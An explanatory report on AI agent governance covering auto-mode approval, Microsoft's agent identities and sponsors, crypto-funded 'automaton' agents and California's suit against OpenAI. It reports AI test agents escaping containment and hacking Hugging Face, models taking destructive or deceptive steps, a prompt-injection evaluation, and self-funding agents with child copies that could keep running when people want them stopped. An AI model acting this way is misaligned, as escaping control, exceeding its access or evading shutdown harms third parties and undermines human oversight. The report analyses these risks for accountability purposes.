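In one of Anthropic's tests, Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, tried 720 times to hijack Claude with hidden instructions while auto mode was on, and failed every time. But with auto mode off and no other safeguards, only 0.09% of attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded. Most of the protection came from the models, so the result is weaker evidence of auto mode's effectiveness than it seems.

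Most of the figures supporting automatic review come from the two companies that sell it. Both can also earn more when agents run longer, because customers on metered billing pay for the extra tokens. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to dismiss on those grounds, but an independent team should repeat the experiment with developers working on their own code.

On present evidence, asking for approval of every command and never asking are both poor safeguards. Wu and colleagues found that 65% of developers wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% when their instructions were ambiguous. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A sandbox, narrow credentials and delayed deletion can address much of the remaining risk.

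Companies also need to know afterwards who allowed an action. Codex can record each decision and whether it came from a person or a setting, but this logging is off by default. Only 20% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed logged or audited what their agents did.

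## Named human sponsors for agents inside companies

A company that runs hundreds of agents needs to know who is responsible for each one, even after the employee who set it up has left. Microsoft addresses this by giving every agent its own entry in the company's directory and requiring a human sponsor for it. Entra Agent ID creates these entries in Entra, the system many companies already use to manage employees' accounts and logins. Agent 365, a service launched in May 2026, lists and monitors the agents. Microsoft (2026) reports that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in it by November, though that figure doesn't show how many are in regular use.

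### How an agent gets its own identity

Suppose a company wants an agent to handle employees' requests for access to its systems. A developer creates a blueprint, a template that holds the credentials and shared policies for one or more agents. The developer then uses the blueprint to create an agent identity and grants it the permissions the agent needs. According to Microsoft, the identity has no password or key of its own, so the blueprint's credentials are used to get an access token for it, like those banks give to connected apps.

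Some agents also get a user account, because email and certain other systems work only with user accounts. Microsoft's example is an AI sales representative with its own mailbox, an entry in the company address book and a human manager in the organisation chart.

### Owners, sponsors and managers

Microsoft divides responsibility for an agent among three roles.

| Role | Answers for | Powers over the agent | Compulsory? |
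|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Settings, credentials and daily operation | Change settings, add owners and sponsors, disable, re-enable, delete, restore | No |
| Sponsor | The agent's purpose, and whether it still needs to exist and have access | Disable, delete in a recoverable way, change sponsors, request access for it | Yes |
| Manager | The agent's place in the company hierarchy | Request access for its user account | No |

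The only compulsory role, the sponsor, therefore can't change the agent's settings. An agent may have no owner, or its owner may be another program. A sponsor who disables an agent by mistake has to ask an owner or administrator to restore it. Microsoft's documentation listed re-enabling an agent among the sponsor's powers until September 2026, when Microsoft corrected it, according to *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026).

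An agent identity in Entra can have up to 100 sponsors, including up to five groups, and every member of a group has a sponsor's powers. Guests from outside the company can also be sponsors. If an employee creates an agent without naming a sponsor, Entra normally makes that employee the sponsor. If a program creates the agent, the program must name the people or groups who will sponsor it. The rules require a named sponsor but don't mention getting the sponsor's agreement.

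### When a sponsor leaves

Suppose Nadia, who sponsors the access agent, leaves the company. Entra automatically passes the sponsorship to her manager. Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that this happens silently unless the company sets up notifications. The agent keeps its permissions, and the manager may not know he is now responsible for it.

To prevent this, Microsoft offers automated tasks that email the manager and any co-sponsors when a sponsor changes jobs or leaves. These tasks require an Agent 365 licence, according to itelio's *Microsoft Agent 365 becomes generally available (GA)*. Without one, the register still lists a person for the agent, but the company has to notify that person itself.

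In an August 2025 notice, Microsoft said administrators would be able to find, review, block or delete Copilot agents whose creators had left the company. The option to assign a new owner was due in October.

Companies can also require sponsors or owners to confirm periodically that an agent is still needed. Microsoft employee Lou Adesida said companies still had to do these reviews manually, in the discussion under Perina's (2026) announcement of a Microsoft online event. Microsoft is previewing a policy that disables agents after 90 days of inactivity, but it won't disable an unwanted agent that runs every night.

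### How a company revokes access

A sponsor can disable an agent's identity with a single button, which is the simplest way to stop one agent. Entra then blocks users from the agent and stops issuing it access tokens, according to *Manage Agent Identities End User* (2026). The agent might not stop at once, because a token it already holds may work until it expires. Disabling the blueprint should stop every agent that relies on it.

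Administrators can also block all agent identities in the company. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* recommends first running the block in a mode that only records what it would stop. A company should do that well before an emergency, because a real block may break agents that staff depend on. Some Microsoft products may also respond to a block by switching to ordinary application accounts, which lack the tracking and controls designed for agents. Agents built with earlier versions of Microsoft's tools may already use such accounts, and a block on agent identities would probably miss them.

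Deleting an agent leaves its user account behind. The account can't log in, but Microsoft notes that the directory doesn't show it as disabled or deleted, so someone has to find and remove it.

### One wrong change in the log

Suppose the access agent receives a request to let Dan Price, a new payroll clerk, see salary records. It instead adds Dan Pryce, a contractor, to the group with access to those records. A week later, an investigator opens Entra's audit log.

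If the agent had been using Nadia's login, the log would show her name. The agentType field in Entra's logs would read "notAgentic", just as if she had made the change herself, so the investigator would need other evidence, such as the harness's own records. A bank faces the same difficulty when a customer shares a password with an agent. To stop the agent, the company would have to change Nadia's password or suspend her account, which would also interrupt her work.

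If the agent has its own identity, the log includes its name, its blueprint and the label "agenticAppInstance", according to Microsoft. The investigator can look up the sponsor and disable the agent without affecting Nadia's account. The agent may also have far fewer permissions than she does, which limits the harm it can do.

An agent with its own identity can still work on an employee's behalf, which Microsoft (2026) calls delegated access. The access token lists the employee as the subject and the agent as the actor, so the records can show both.

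To find out why the agent chose the wrong Dan, the investigator would need the original request and the model's output as well as these log entries. Several copies of an agent can also run at once under the same identity, in which case Entra's log may not show which copy made the mistake.

Companies also have to adapt their monitoring. Microsoft's *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic* warns that existing alerts don't recognise the new agent types. In June 2026, a separate log of programs' requests for Microsoft data still listed agents as ordinary applications or users.

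### Research on identity and delegation

Two papers from January 2025 set out much of the reasoning for systems like this. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue that training agents to behave well isn't enough, because agents from different makers will have to deal with one another and with strangers. They propose shared systems outside the agents, comparable to HTTPS, which secures web connections. These would attribute actions to particular agents and people, shape how agents interact, and detect and remedy harm.

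For attribution, the paper suggests linking an agent to the legal identity of a person or company, certifying claims about how it behaves, and giving each running agent an ID. Entra's sponsor field is a limited way to link an agent to a person, since it works only within one company. The paper catalogues research directions and leaves much open, including who would run these systems and why companies would adopt them. Even a reliable link to a person doesn't show whether that person could have prevented harm the agent caused.

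*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) offers a more specific design that extends the login standards OAuth and OpenID Connect. A website or other service would receive one credential for the user, another for the agent, and a delegation token that records what the user has allowed the agent to do. The paper also proposes software that turns instructions in ordinary language into precise access rules. If Nadia told the agent to "handle routine access requests", for example, the software might draft a list of the groups the agent could change.

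As with AP2's mandates, a delegation token could be valid even if the software had misread her instructions. A correct token wouldn't have prevented the mistake with the two Dans either, because the agent had permission to add people to the group but added the wrong Dan.

A valid identity also doesn't prove which model is running. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, describe an operator who registers an agent, builds a good reputation and then secretly replaces the model. They propose to tie the identity to a fingerprint of the model, check the agent's behaviour over time and bind it to a responsible human. A company that rents a closed model would need the model provider's help with the fingerprint. Their design doesn't address stolen employee logins.

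### Agents that start other agents

Suppose the access agent asks a personnel agent which Dan works in payroll. The personnel agent creates a temporary agent to search the staff records, then deletes its identity when the search ends. Microsoft describes temporary identities as a way to limit the damage if an attacker takes over an agent, because the permissions end with the task. But if the temporary agent returned the wrong Dan, the investigator would find that its identity had been deleted.

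The log still records the blueprint, but many agents may share it. Entra's access tokens can also include the identity of an agent's parent application, which Microsoft recommends recording for audits. Investigators can use that to find the group of agents involved, but not to tell which agent assigned the task. And because the program that creates a temporary agent also sets its sponsor, one employee could sponsor thousands of agents that each existed for a few minutes.

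Current access tokens show who is acting now. IETF's *OAuth Delegation Chain* (2026), a draft proposal for an internet standard, would add a record of every delegation in order, which could include the limits set at each step. Each party could also sign its own delegation, so that no agent could invent or deny one by itself. Every system in the chain would have to support the proposal, however. The record would show how authority passed from the access agent to the temporary one, but probably not which of them confused the names.

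The chain may also extend beyond the company. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, compares three settings: one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations share a system under agreed rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. A company has the most control in the first setting and the least in the third. Nadia could disable her own company's agent, but not a supplier's agent that had already acted on its request.

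### What a sponsor can answer for

A named sponsor is useful even with limited powers. Investigators know whom to ask, and the head of a team can often judge better than a developer whether an agent is still needed. If sponsors have no technical control, someone who steals a sponsor's login also can't change the agent's settings.

But Nadia may not know enough to supervise the agent. Microsoft expects sponsors to help judge, during a security incident, whether an agent's behaviour was normal. Nadia knows the agent should handle access requests, but she probably can't tell whether a badly written tool, a vague instruction or a new model version made it confuse two names.

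She may also lack the power to fix the problem. She can't require the agent to get approval before it changes the salary group, but she can ask an owner to add that requirement. She can also disable the agent, but that would leave everyone's requests waiting, and she may hesitate because she can't turn it back on herself.

Agent 365's licence sets no fixed limit on how many agents one person can oversee. Someone who sponsored 2,000 agents and reviewed each for five minutes every quarter would spend about 167 hours a quarter on reviews, or roughly a month of full-time work.

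A sponsor can fairly answer for whether an agent should exist and what it should have access to, if she agreed to the role and has time for it. It makes less sense to blame her for a technical fault that only an owner could have found or repaired. To address this, companies could require a human owner for every agent, ask sponsors to accept the role and limit how many agents each sponsor takes on. These measures would not settle who is legally liable to an outsider who suffers a loss.

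### What the register costs and who keeps it

Microsoft charges for Agent 365 per user rather than per agent, and in June 2026 listed it at 15 dollars per user a month. Office staff also needed a Microsoft 365 E5 subscription, which has cost 60 dollars since July, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). Microsoft also sells both in a 99-dollar bundle called E7, which includes its Copilot assistant. Directions on Microsoft advises most organisations to try E7 with a small group of heavy AI users before buying it more widely.

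Agent 365 alone costs $7,500 a month for 500 licensed employees, whether they have 50 agents or 50,000, so a company saves nothing on the fee by retiring old agents. Agents that need a full Windows desktop cost an extra 40 cents an hour for each virtual computer, or $288 for one that runs continuously for 30 days.

Agent identities, the register and basic controls such as blocking an agent come with any Microsoft cloud subscription. Paid features include automated agent management and threat detection. Anyone who uses, manages or sponsors an agent that relies on those paid features needs a licence. Microsoft acknowledges that companies have limited ways to identify these users, and recommends buying licences broadly.

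In November Microsoft began extending Entra identities to agents built on platforms from other companies, including Google, Salesforce, Anthropic and OpenAI. This lets a company find agents from many suppliers and revoke their access in one place. On some platforms, Microsoft's Agent 365 can also show what people asked an agent, what it did and which models it used. Microsoft therefore hosts records of how its customers use agents that compete with its own.

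A company that relies on the register will find it harder to leave Microsoft, because it would have to recreate identities, permissions and sponsor assignments elsewhere and keep the old logs for later investigations. Microsoft can also change what it charges for. Once Agent 365 went on general sale, companies already using the sponsor workflows needed a licence to keep using them.

The legal register that Blycha and colleagues propose could reduce dependence on one vendor, but whoever ran it would have considerable power, and the paper leaves open how it would be governed. A company can already partly protect itself by regularly saving its own copy of the list of agents, sponsors and permissions, so it can still find an agent's sponsor if Microsoft's service is unavailable.

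## Agents that hold cryptocurrency and pay their own costs

Muse pays with its user's card, and a company's agent spends the company's money. An agent with a cryptocurrency wallet seems to need neither, because a program can create a wallet and spend from it without a bank, card or identity check. Some developers have built agents meant to earn cryptocurrency and pay for their own computing with it. In published accounts, such agents earn far less than they cost, and people pay the difference.

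### What a wallet is

A blockchain is a public record of transfers that many computers maintain together. It shows how much money each address holds, like a bank's record of accounts but without customers' names. A wallet stores an address's private key, which is a long secret number. To send money, the wallet uses the key to create a digital signature for that transfer. The network accepts the transfer if the signature matches the address.

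Whoever has a wallet's private key can spend the money in it. If two people have copies, either can empty the wallet, and no bank can replace a lost key or reverse a payment made with a stolen one. A signature on a payment doesn't show whether a person or a program made it. Having the key therefore gives control of the money but doesn't determine who owns it. If someone puts 20 dollars into a wallet for an agent to use, the money still legally belongs to that person.

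*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) describes this all-or-nothing control as a poor fit for agents and recommends wallets with spending caps, time limits, lists of approved recipients, emergency revocation and human approval above a set amount. Some wallet developers already separate the agent's powers from the user's. In TON's *Agentic wallet contracts*, an unaudited preview of a design for the TON blockchain, the agent creates its own key, and the user then sets up a wallet that records the user as owner and the agent as operator. The wallet company MetaMask offers wallets whose keys it keeps in a protected part of its servers that the agent can't read.

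### A three-cent payment with x402

x402 is a method for paying for things over the web without opening an account with the seller. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and the internet company Cloudflare developed it, and it went into use in May 2025. It takes its name from code 402, "Payment Required", which the web's designers reserved in 1997 and hardly anyone used.

Suppose an agent has 5 dollars in its wallet and needs a company's registration record, which a data seller offers for 3 cents. The payment follows the sequence in Coinbase's *How it works*.

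1. The agent asks the seller's server for the record.
2. The server replies with code 402, the price, the address to pay and the accepted currencies. Here it asks for 30,000 units of USDC, a stablecoin, which is a cryptocurrency designed to keep a steady value. One USDC is worth a dollar and divides into a million units, so 30,000 units are 3 cents.
3. The agent's wallet signs an authorisation for that amount to that address. The agent repeats its request with the authorisation attached.
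4. The server asks a facilitator, a company such as Coinbase, to verify the payment.
5. The server prepares the record but doesn't send it yet.
6. The facilitator settles the payment on the blockchain, which moves the 3 cents to the seller.
7. The server sends the record and confirms the payment. The agent has $4.97 left.

A card company's fixed fee of 30 cents would be ten times the price of the record. Blockchain fees can be a fraction of a cent, and sellers can reduce them further by combining payments. Circle, which issues USDC, collects many signed authorisations and settles them together, so it pays the network's fee once per batch.

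The agent pays before it sees the record, and x402 has no equivalent of a card refund if the record is wrong. One wrong record loses only 3 cents, but an agent stuck in a loop that bought one every second would spend $108 in an hour. If its wallet held only $5, it would have to stop after 166 purchases. A signed mandate can also set limits in advance, and AP2 includes a sample that uses x402.

### Truth Terminal's wallet

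Truth Terminal became famous in 2024 as possibly the first AI millionaire. Andy Ayrey, a designer from New Zealand, made it by training one of Meta's open-weight Llama models on strange conversations between chatbots, and it began posting on X that June. In July the investor Marc Andreessen offered it $50,000 in bitcoin. *Truth Terminal*, a reconstruction of events on the forum LessWrong, found that the money went to Ayrey's wallet. According to Ettinger, in *Is an AI that developed its own meme-based religion about to become*, whoever controlled that wallet then moved most of the bitcoin through a series of other wallets.

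In October someone created a token called GOAT, based on a crude joke that Truth Terminal often repeated. Ayrey asked the bot whether it endorsed the token, it said yes, and the price rose sharply. Traders sent tokens to a wallet in the bot's name. *Terminal Of Truths* (2024), by the blockchain-tracing company Arkham, valued the wallet at about $656,000 on 15 October, nearly all of it in GOAT. Arkham noted that the bot had needed people's help to create the wallet.

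Ayrey also controlled the wallet. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder* reports that he said he managed it and would transfer it to a trust or similar entity. He promised not to change its holdings until there was a transparent way to make such decisions. He also personally held 1.25 million GOAT that others had given him, so he stood to gain if the bot's posts raised the price. He said he had stopped trading once the token took off.

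In January 2025 Ayrey announced a foundation to manage the wallet and the project's intellectual property. According to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* (2025), he and a financial committee had already agreed to sell some of the wallet's Fartcoin, another token, to an anonymous buyer. They used part of the proceeds to buy more GOAT. Vasileva reported in *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal* that more than $7.4 million of Fartcoin remained.

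The value of Truth Terminal's wallet came mainly from gifts of tokens, not from trading profits or payment for work that customers had ordered. The agent's posts helped attract the gifts, and some senders may have wanted publicity, so the tokens resemble the free products that companies send to influencers.

It is less clear who has paid for Truth Terminal's computing. The bot asked Andreessen for money for its creator and for better hardware, which suggests that Ayrey paid for it at first. The foundation can now buy processors and hire staff. Because the model is open-weight, Meta can't withdraw the copy that Ayrey adapted, but whoever runs the server can shut the bot down.

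### Automatons that have to earn their keep

On 17 February 2026 a developer called Sigil announced the automaton, an open-source agent meant to pay for itself. Conway Research's *Automaton* describes how it works. To create an agent, a person downloads the program and enters a name, an opening instruction and their own wallet address. The program then generates a wallet for the agent. The creator can add money with a simple command, and the agent spends its balance on servers and AI models. As the balance falls, the agent switches to a cheaper model and drops less important tasks, and it stops when the balance reaches zero.

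An automaton can change most of its own code, and a successful one can start a "child" with its own wallet. Three built-in laws forbid it to harm people or deceive, and require it to earn money only through honest work. It can't edit the file that contains these laws, but the model may still not follow them. The design also makes an automaton riskier when it is running out of money, because it then looks for any source of revenue while using a weaker model.

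People and companies are still involved at every stage of running an automaton, although Conway Research promotes automatons as needing no human operator. An automaton creates its wallet on the machine where it runs, so anyone with full control of that machine can probably copy the wallet's key. Many automatons would run on Conway Cloud, which sells computing for stablecoins without an account or an identity check, but Sigil wrote that he had bought more physical servers for it. According to a user's post on the exchange OKX, Conway's own closed servers also handle the accounting and verify payments.

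Conway Cloud offered models including Claude, GPT and Gemini. An automaton has no contract with Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so Conway or another intermediary presumably buys access to the models as an ordinary customer. An automaton could be interrupted by its creator, Conway, the model provider or Circle.

| Who | What they control | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| The creator | The opening instruction, and the machine if the agent runs at home | End the program and probably take the remaining money |
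| Conway | The cloud servers and the record of credits | Turn off the machine or refuse payment |
| The model provider | The model, unless it is open-weight | Cut off Conway's access |
| Circle | USDC | Freeze the USDC at the agent's address |
| A cryptocurrency exchange | Conversion into ordinary money | Demand an identity check or refuse the exchange |

An automaton could avoid some of these controls by using an open-weight model, moving to another host or holding a currency that no company issues. It may never need to convert its money if its suppliers accept cryptocurrency. But those suppliers have to pay for electricity and hardware, and at least one of them will usually need a bank account.

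*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that a wallet gives an agent automation but not autonomy. A wallet lets the agent make payments without asking a person each time, which programs can also do through conventional financial services. It does not enable the agent to decide things for itself or to keep running when others want to stop it, which the survey treats as separate abilities.

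### What self-funding agents have earned

vmxd, in *An AI Agent Spent $39 and Earned $0. The Engineering Was Real*, retells a user's report of running an agent whose description matches the automaton's slogan, though vmxd doesn't name it. Over 14 days the agent completed 276 goals, including drafting proposals that nobody had requested and listing prospective customers.

The best-documented case is a different agent, run by a man in Poland. He described the experiment in Manifund's *Can an AI agent pay for itself?*, a request for funding to continue it. In August 2026 he gave the agent a server and a wallet with 21.50 USDC. A month later he read a balance of 22.61 USDC from the blockchain. The agent never sold anything, and all its income came from bounties, prizes people offer for completing a task. It made 50 submissions and won first place twice, once against 128 people.

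*79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned* (samiopenlife), a third report, is written as an agent's own blog post. Two publishing platforms had closed the agent's accounts, and a marketplace for agents had rejected all its bids.

| Agent | Period | Cost | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent vmxd describes | 14 days | $39.26, for the model | $0 |
| The Polish operator's agent | One month | About $300, for the server | $1.11 |
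| samiopenlife | 79 days | $2,370 | $50 |

The Polish operator estimated that his agent earned about 125 times too little to cover its server, but his own figures of $10 a day in costs and $1.11 a month in earnings put the gap at about 270 times. These three reports are self-selected, and a better agent or business idea might earn much more. The operator warns that his agent may be at fault. Even so, the agent that won prizes against human competitors couldn't find a paying customer.

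### How much of the x402 market is real

An agent needs buyers to earn money by selling data or computing to other agents, and x402 has few. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* counted 109.6 million payments worth $15.0 million between x402's launch and 21 April 2026. It used figures from the analytics company Artemis and excluded the artificial trading and tests that Artemis had identified. The average is about 14 cents per payment, although Visa describes it as a fraction of a cent.

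Sellers can easily make a service look popular through artificial payments, a practice called wash trading. One person can control both the buyer's and the seller's wallet, or a seller can give buyers money to spend in the seller's shop. According to Four Pillars, Artemis classified an average of 64% of x402 transactions as artificial between 9 November 2025 and 7 February 2026, and 90% on the worst day. CryptoRank reports that Artemis estimated 48% of transactions and 81% of transaction value were artificial in December.

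Artemis doesn't publish its detailed method, because traders could use it to avoid detection, so outsiders can't check these percentages. x402station (2026) flagged only 13.4% of calls as suspect in July, but it looked for crude signs, such as one or two buyers making thousands of purchases, and couldn't tell whether wallets had the same owner. Forkast's *The x402 Foundation Activated a 27-Year-Old Internet Code* attributes to Artemis a finding that over 95% of activity was technical signalling, not trade. This is hard to reconcile with Visa's count, which also came from Artemis.

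The estimates of real spending agree more closely. Forkast estimated $28,000 to $40,000 a day, close to the daily average of roughly $43,000 implied by Visa's total. At Muse's average of more than $200 per purchase, fewer than 200 purchases would equal a day of x402 spending. Some x402 payments may come from ordinary scripts with no AI model.

The Polish operator counted sales in one x402 registry. On 21 August, the registry had 15,155 listings and about $32,000 in sales over 30 days. A single gift card seller received 68% of that money, and the median listing earned two cents a month. An agent spending $40 a day on Claude Opus 5.5, as in the earlier OpenClaw example, would have to sell 1,333 three-cent records a day just to pay for the model.

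Agent payments show some signs of growth. Crypto News Navigator's *Agentic payments surge to the highest level in 3 months* cites a finding by the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis that payments of a dollar or more made up 95% of the value agents transferred, up from 49% in early 2025. Chainalysis took this as evidence of maturing demand, but larger payments also weaken the argument that agents need cryptocurrency because cards can't handle very small payments.

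### For and against letting agents hold money

Small payments are still a good reason to give an agent a wallet. With x402, someone who runs OpenClaw at home can buy one database record without a subscription or a card. A wallet holding 5 dollars is also much safer than a shared bank password, because a hijacked agent can lose only that amount.

Open access is the other main benefit. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that blockchains can treat payments from agents and people the same way, whereas a bank or a shop can turn an agent away. This would help small agent providers that large companies have no reason to approve, but it would equally help fraudsters whom banks are right to refuse.

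The lack of an identity check becomes a serious problem when an agent causes harm. Suppose an automaton sells a false company record to a buyer who then loses $5,000. The blockchain shows the address that received the payment but no name. Automatons also register an identity there, but it doesn't reveal who started them. The buyer might trace the wallet's first deposit to an exchange that had checked the creator's passport, and ask a court to order the exchange to disclose the creator's name. Few people would do that for a small loss, and a careful creator could hide the trail.

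Stopping the agent could also be difficult. Its creator might have lost interest, and if Conway turned off one machine, a child agent could keep running elsewhere with its own money. *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* (Christopher, 2026) reports that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, objected that the automaton lengthens the time before people notice and correct what an AI does. Nader Dabit, a software executive, replied that cryptocurrency has always advanced through strange experiments. Christopher partly agrees with both and suggests testing such agents in controlled settings.

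*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) argues that governments and developers should work out the rules before economically independent agents become common. Agents have earned little so far, which leaves time to do that. But low earnings do little to stop someone from deliberately funding a harmful agent, since that agent doesn't need to make a profit.

### A company or trust as the legal holder

One solution is to give the money in the wallet a legal owner, such as a company, that can sign contracts, pay tax and appear in court, while the agent uses a key with a low spending limit. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* favours having the wallet itself enforce the firmest limits, such as spending caps and approved recipients, so that they hold even if the model doesn't follow its instructions.

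Another possibility is a trust, in which trustees would legally own the money and manage it for a stated purpose, such as maintaining the agent. An agent has no legal rights and can't enforce the trust's terms, so a person would need the power to take careless trustees to court. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* notes that Idaho and Utah have passed laws declaring that AI is not a legal person. Such laws prevent an agent from owning a wallet in its own name, but needn't stop a company or trustees from owning one for it.

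Truth Terminal's foundation is the closest working example. Ayrey describes it as a short-term solution and hopes the project will eventually become an autonomous entity. For now, people make the project's financial decisions, so creditors and courts have someone to deal with. Those people may still put their own interests before the project's. Publishing their names, their personal token holdings and the rules for selling assets would make it easier to check whether they do.

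A legal owner helps an injured buyer only if it has money and can be made to pay. A company with $20 in its wallet couldn't cover a $5,000 loss, so a legislature that recognised such companies could require insurance or a minimum reserve. At least one human officer should also be able to move the funds. If only the agent had the key, no person could sign the transfer when a court ordered the company to pay.

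## Who answers in law for an agent's acts: California's suit against OpenAI and earlier rulings

Nobody can sue an AI agent, so after a loss a court has to identify the person or company behind the agent. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. No customer had given them the task. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, and the case raises the question of how far a developer is responsible when there is no user to share the blame.

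### What California alleges

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission and misled the public about the safety of its testing. The second is public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe tests.

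Both claims rest on the same duty. The California Attorney General's Office argues in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that AI developers, like any business, must work safely, transparently and within the law. For OpenAI, that would mean containing its agents during tests, monitoring them and telling the truth about both. The state adds that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from a company's experiments.

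OpenAI's leaders have taken a different view of who should prepare for AI's risks. Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, once compared AI safety to road safety, which society improved with better roads, seat belts and traffic laws while people kept driving, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta also mentioned cars, but to argue that nobody should build or test dangerous things without proper safeguards, as KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports. Altman and Pachocki's comparison fits products already in public use better than it fits accidents during a manufacturer's own testing.

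### Whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack

California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". According to the complaint, OpenAI knew that its models could carry out cyberattacks and sometimes took destructive or deceptive steps to finish a task, but during testing it removed safeguards that it applies to released models and used a test environment with exploitable flaws. In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had already got out. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it, days later.

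Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the attack felt "very weird and unprecedented", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, which is some evidence that it was hard to foresee. But courts usually ask whether a defendant could foresee the kind of harm, and Blycha and colleagues argue that an agent's unpredictability is therefore part of the foreseeable risk. They cite *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a 1963 British case in which workers left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole and a boy knocked one in. The explosion that burned him was unexpected, but the judges still found liability because burns from a lamp were foreseeable. By the same reasoning, OpenAI could be liable without having foreseen an attack on Hugging Face in particular.

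OpenAI's knowledge is relevant to California's nuisance claim, even though the state isn't suing for negligence, where foreseeability matters most. In 2017 a California appeals court held paint makers liable for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing its dangers. That hazard was in a great many houses, though, and OpenAI could reply that an attack on one company's servers didn't harm the public.

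The state therefore points to other incidents, including access to non-public data on Australian government websites in June. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not confirmed cyberattacks.

### The remedies and OpenAI's answer

California wants the court to make OpenAI monitor its agents and secure its test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). It also wants OpenAI to return money it gained through unfair competition, give up profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). Counting misleading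 statements separately could make the total much higher. Even so, an order that changed how OpenAI tests its models would probably affect the company more than the penalties.

KPBS reports that the state also wants damages, but the complaint's title lists only civil penalties and equitable relief (court orders and similar remedies). Hugging Face would probably have to bring its own case to recover its losses.

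OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The state disputes how open OpenAI has been, alleging that the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

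Pusateri is right that the problem isn't unique to OpenAI, since Anthropic and Meta have also reported break-ins by their AI systems. But a common failing can still be unlawful, and other companies face similar claims. Four nonprofit groups name Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), dated four days before the state's suit. Their examples include an agent that sent a false report to Philadelphia's police. No court had ruled on California's claims by late November.

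### Blaming the software

OpenAI has described the July attack as evidence that agents can take dangerous actions "that no human directed". That may be accurate, but it is a poor legal defence. Air Canada tried a similar argument about a chatbot on its website. In 2022 the chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that a passenger could buy a full-price ticket and claim the lower bereavement fare within 90 days. The airline's actual policy didn't allow claims after travel, and it refused him the refund.

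In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected the suggestion that the airline's chatbot was responsible for its own words. It found that the airline had failed to take reasonable care over the accuracy of its website, and awarded Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. It didn't have to decide whether the airline could recover the money from whoever supplied the chatbot.

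California has since put the same principle into a statute, Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*. The defendant may still dispute causation or foreseeability and present evidence that someone else was at fault.

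AB 316 doesn't make anyone automatically liable. According to a California Legislature analysis of the bill, someone suing for negligence must still prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the damage. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI in California, OpenAI couldn't defend itself by saying that its agents had acted on their own, but it could argue that Hugging Face's security was partly to blame. It is less clear whether AB 316 affects the state's case, because the law refers to harm "to the plaintiff".

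A software supplier may also be liable when its customer is. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a job applicant sued Workday, whose software employers had used to screen him. A federal judge in California let him pursue the claim that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, in the legal sense of someone acting on another's behalf. The judge ruled early in the case, under discrimination law, and did not decide whether Workday had discriminated.

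### Contracts made by a program

American law accepted contracts made by software long before language models existed. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999. Under the act, two programs can form a contract even if no person knew what the programs were doing or read the terms. New York has its own law. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, which applies nationwide, bars courts from rejecting a contract merely because a program helped form it, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

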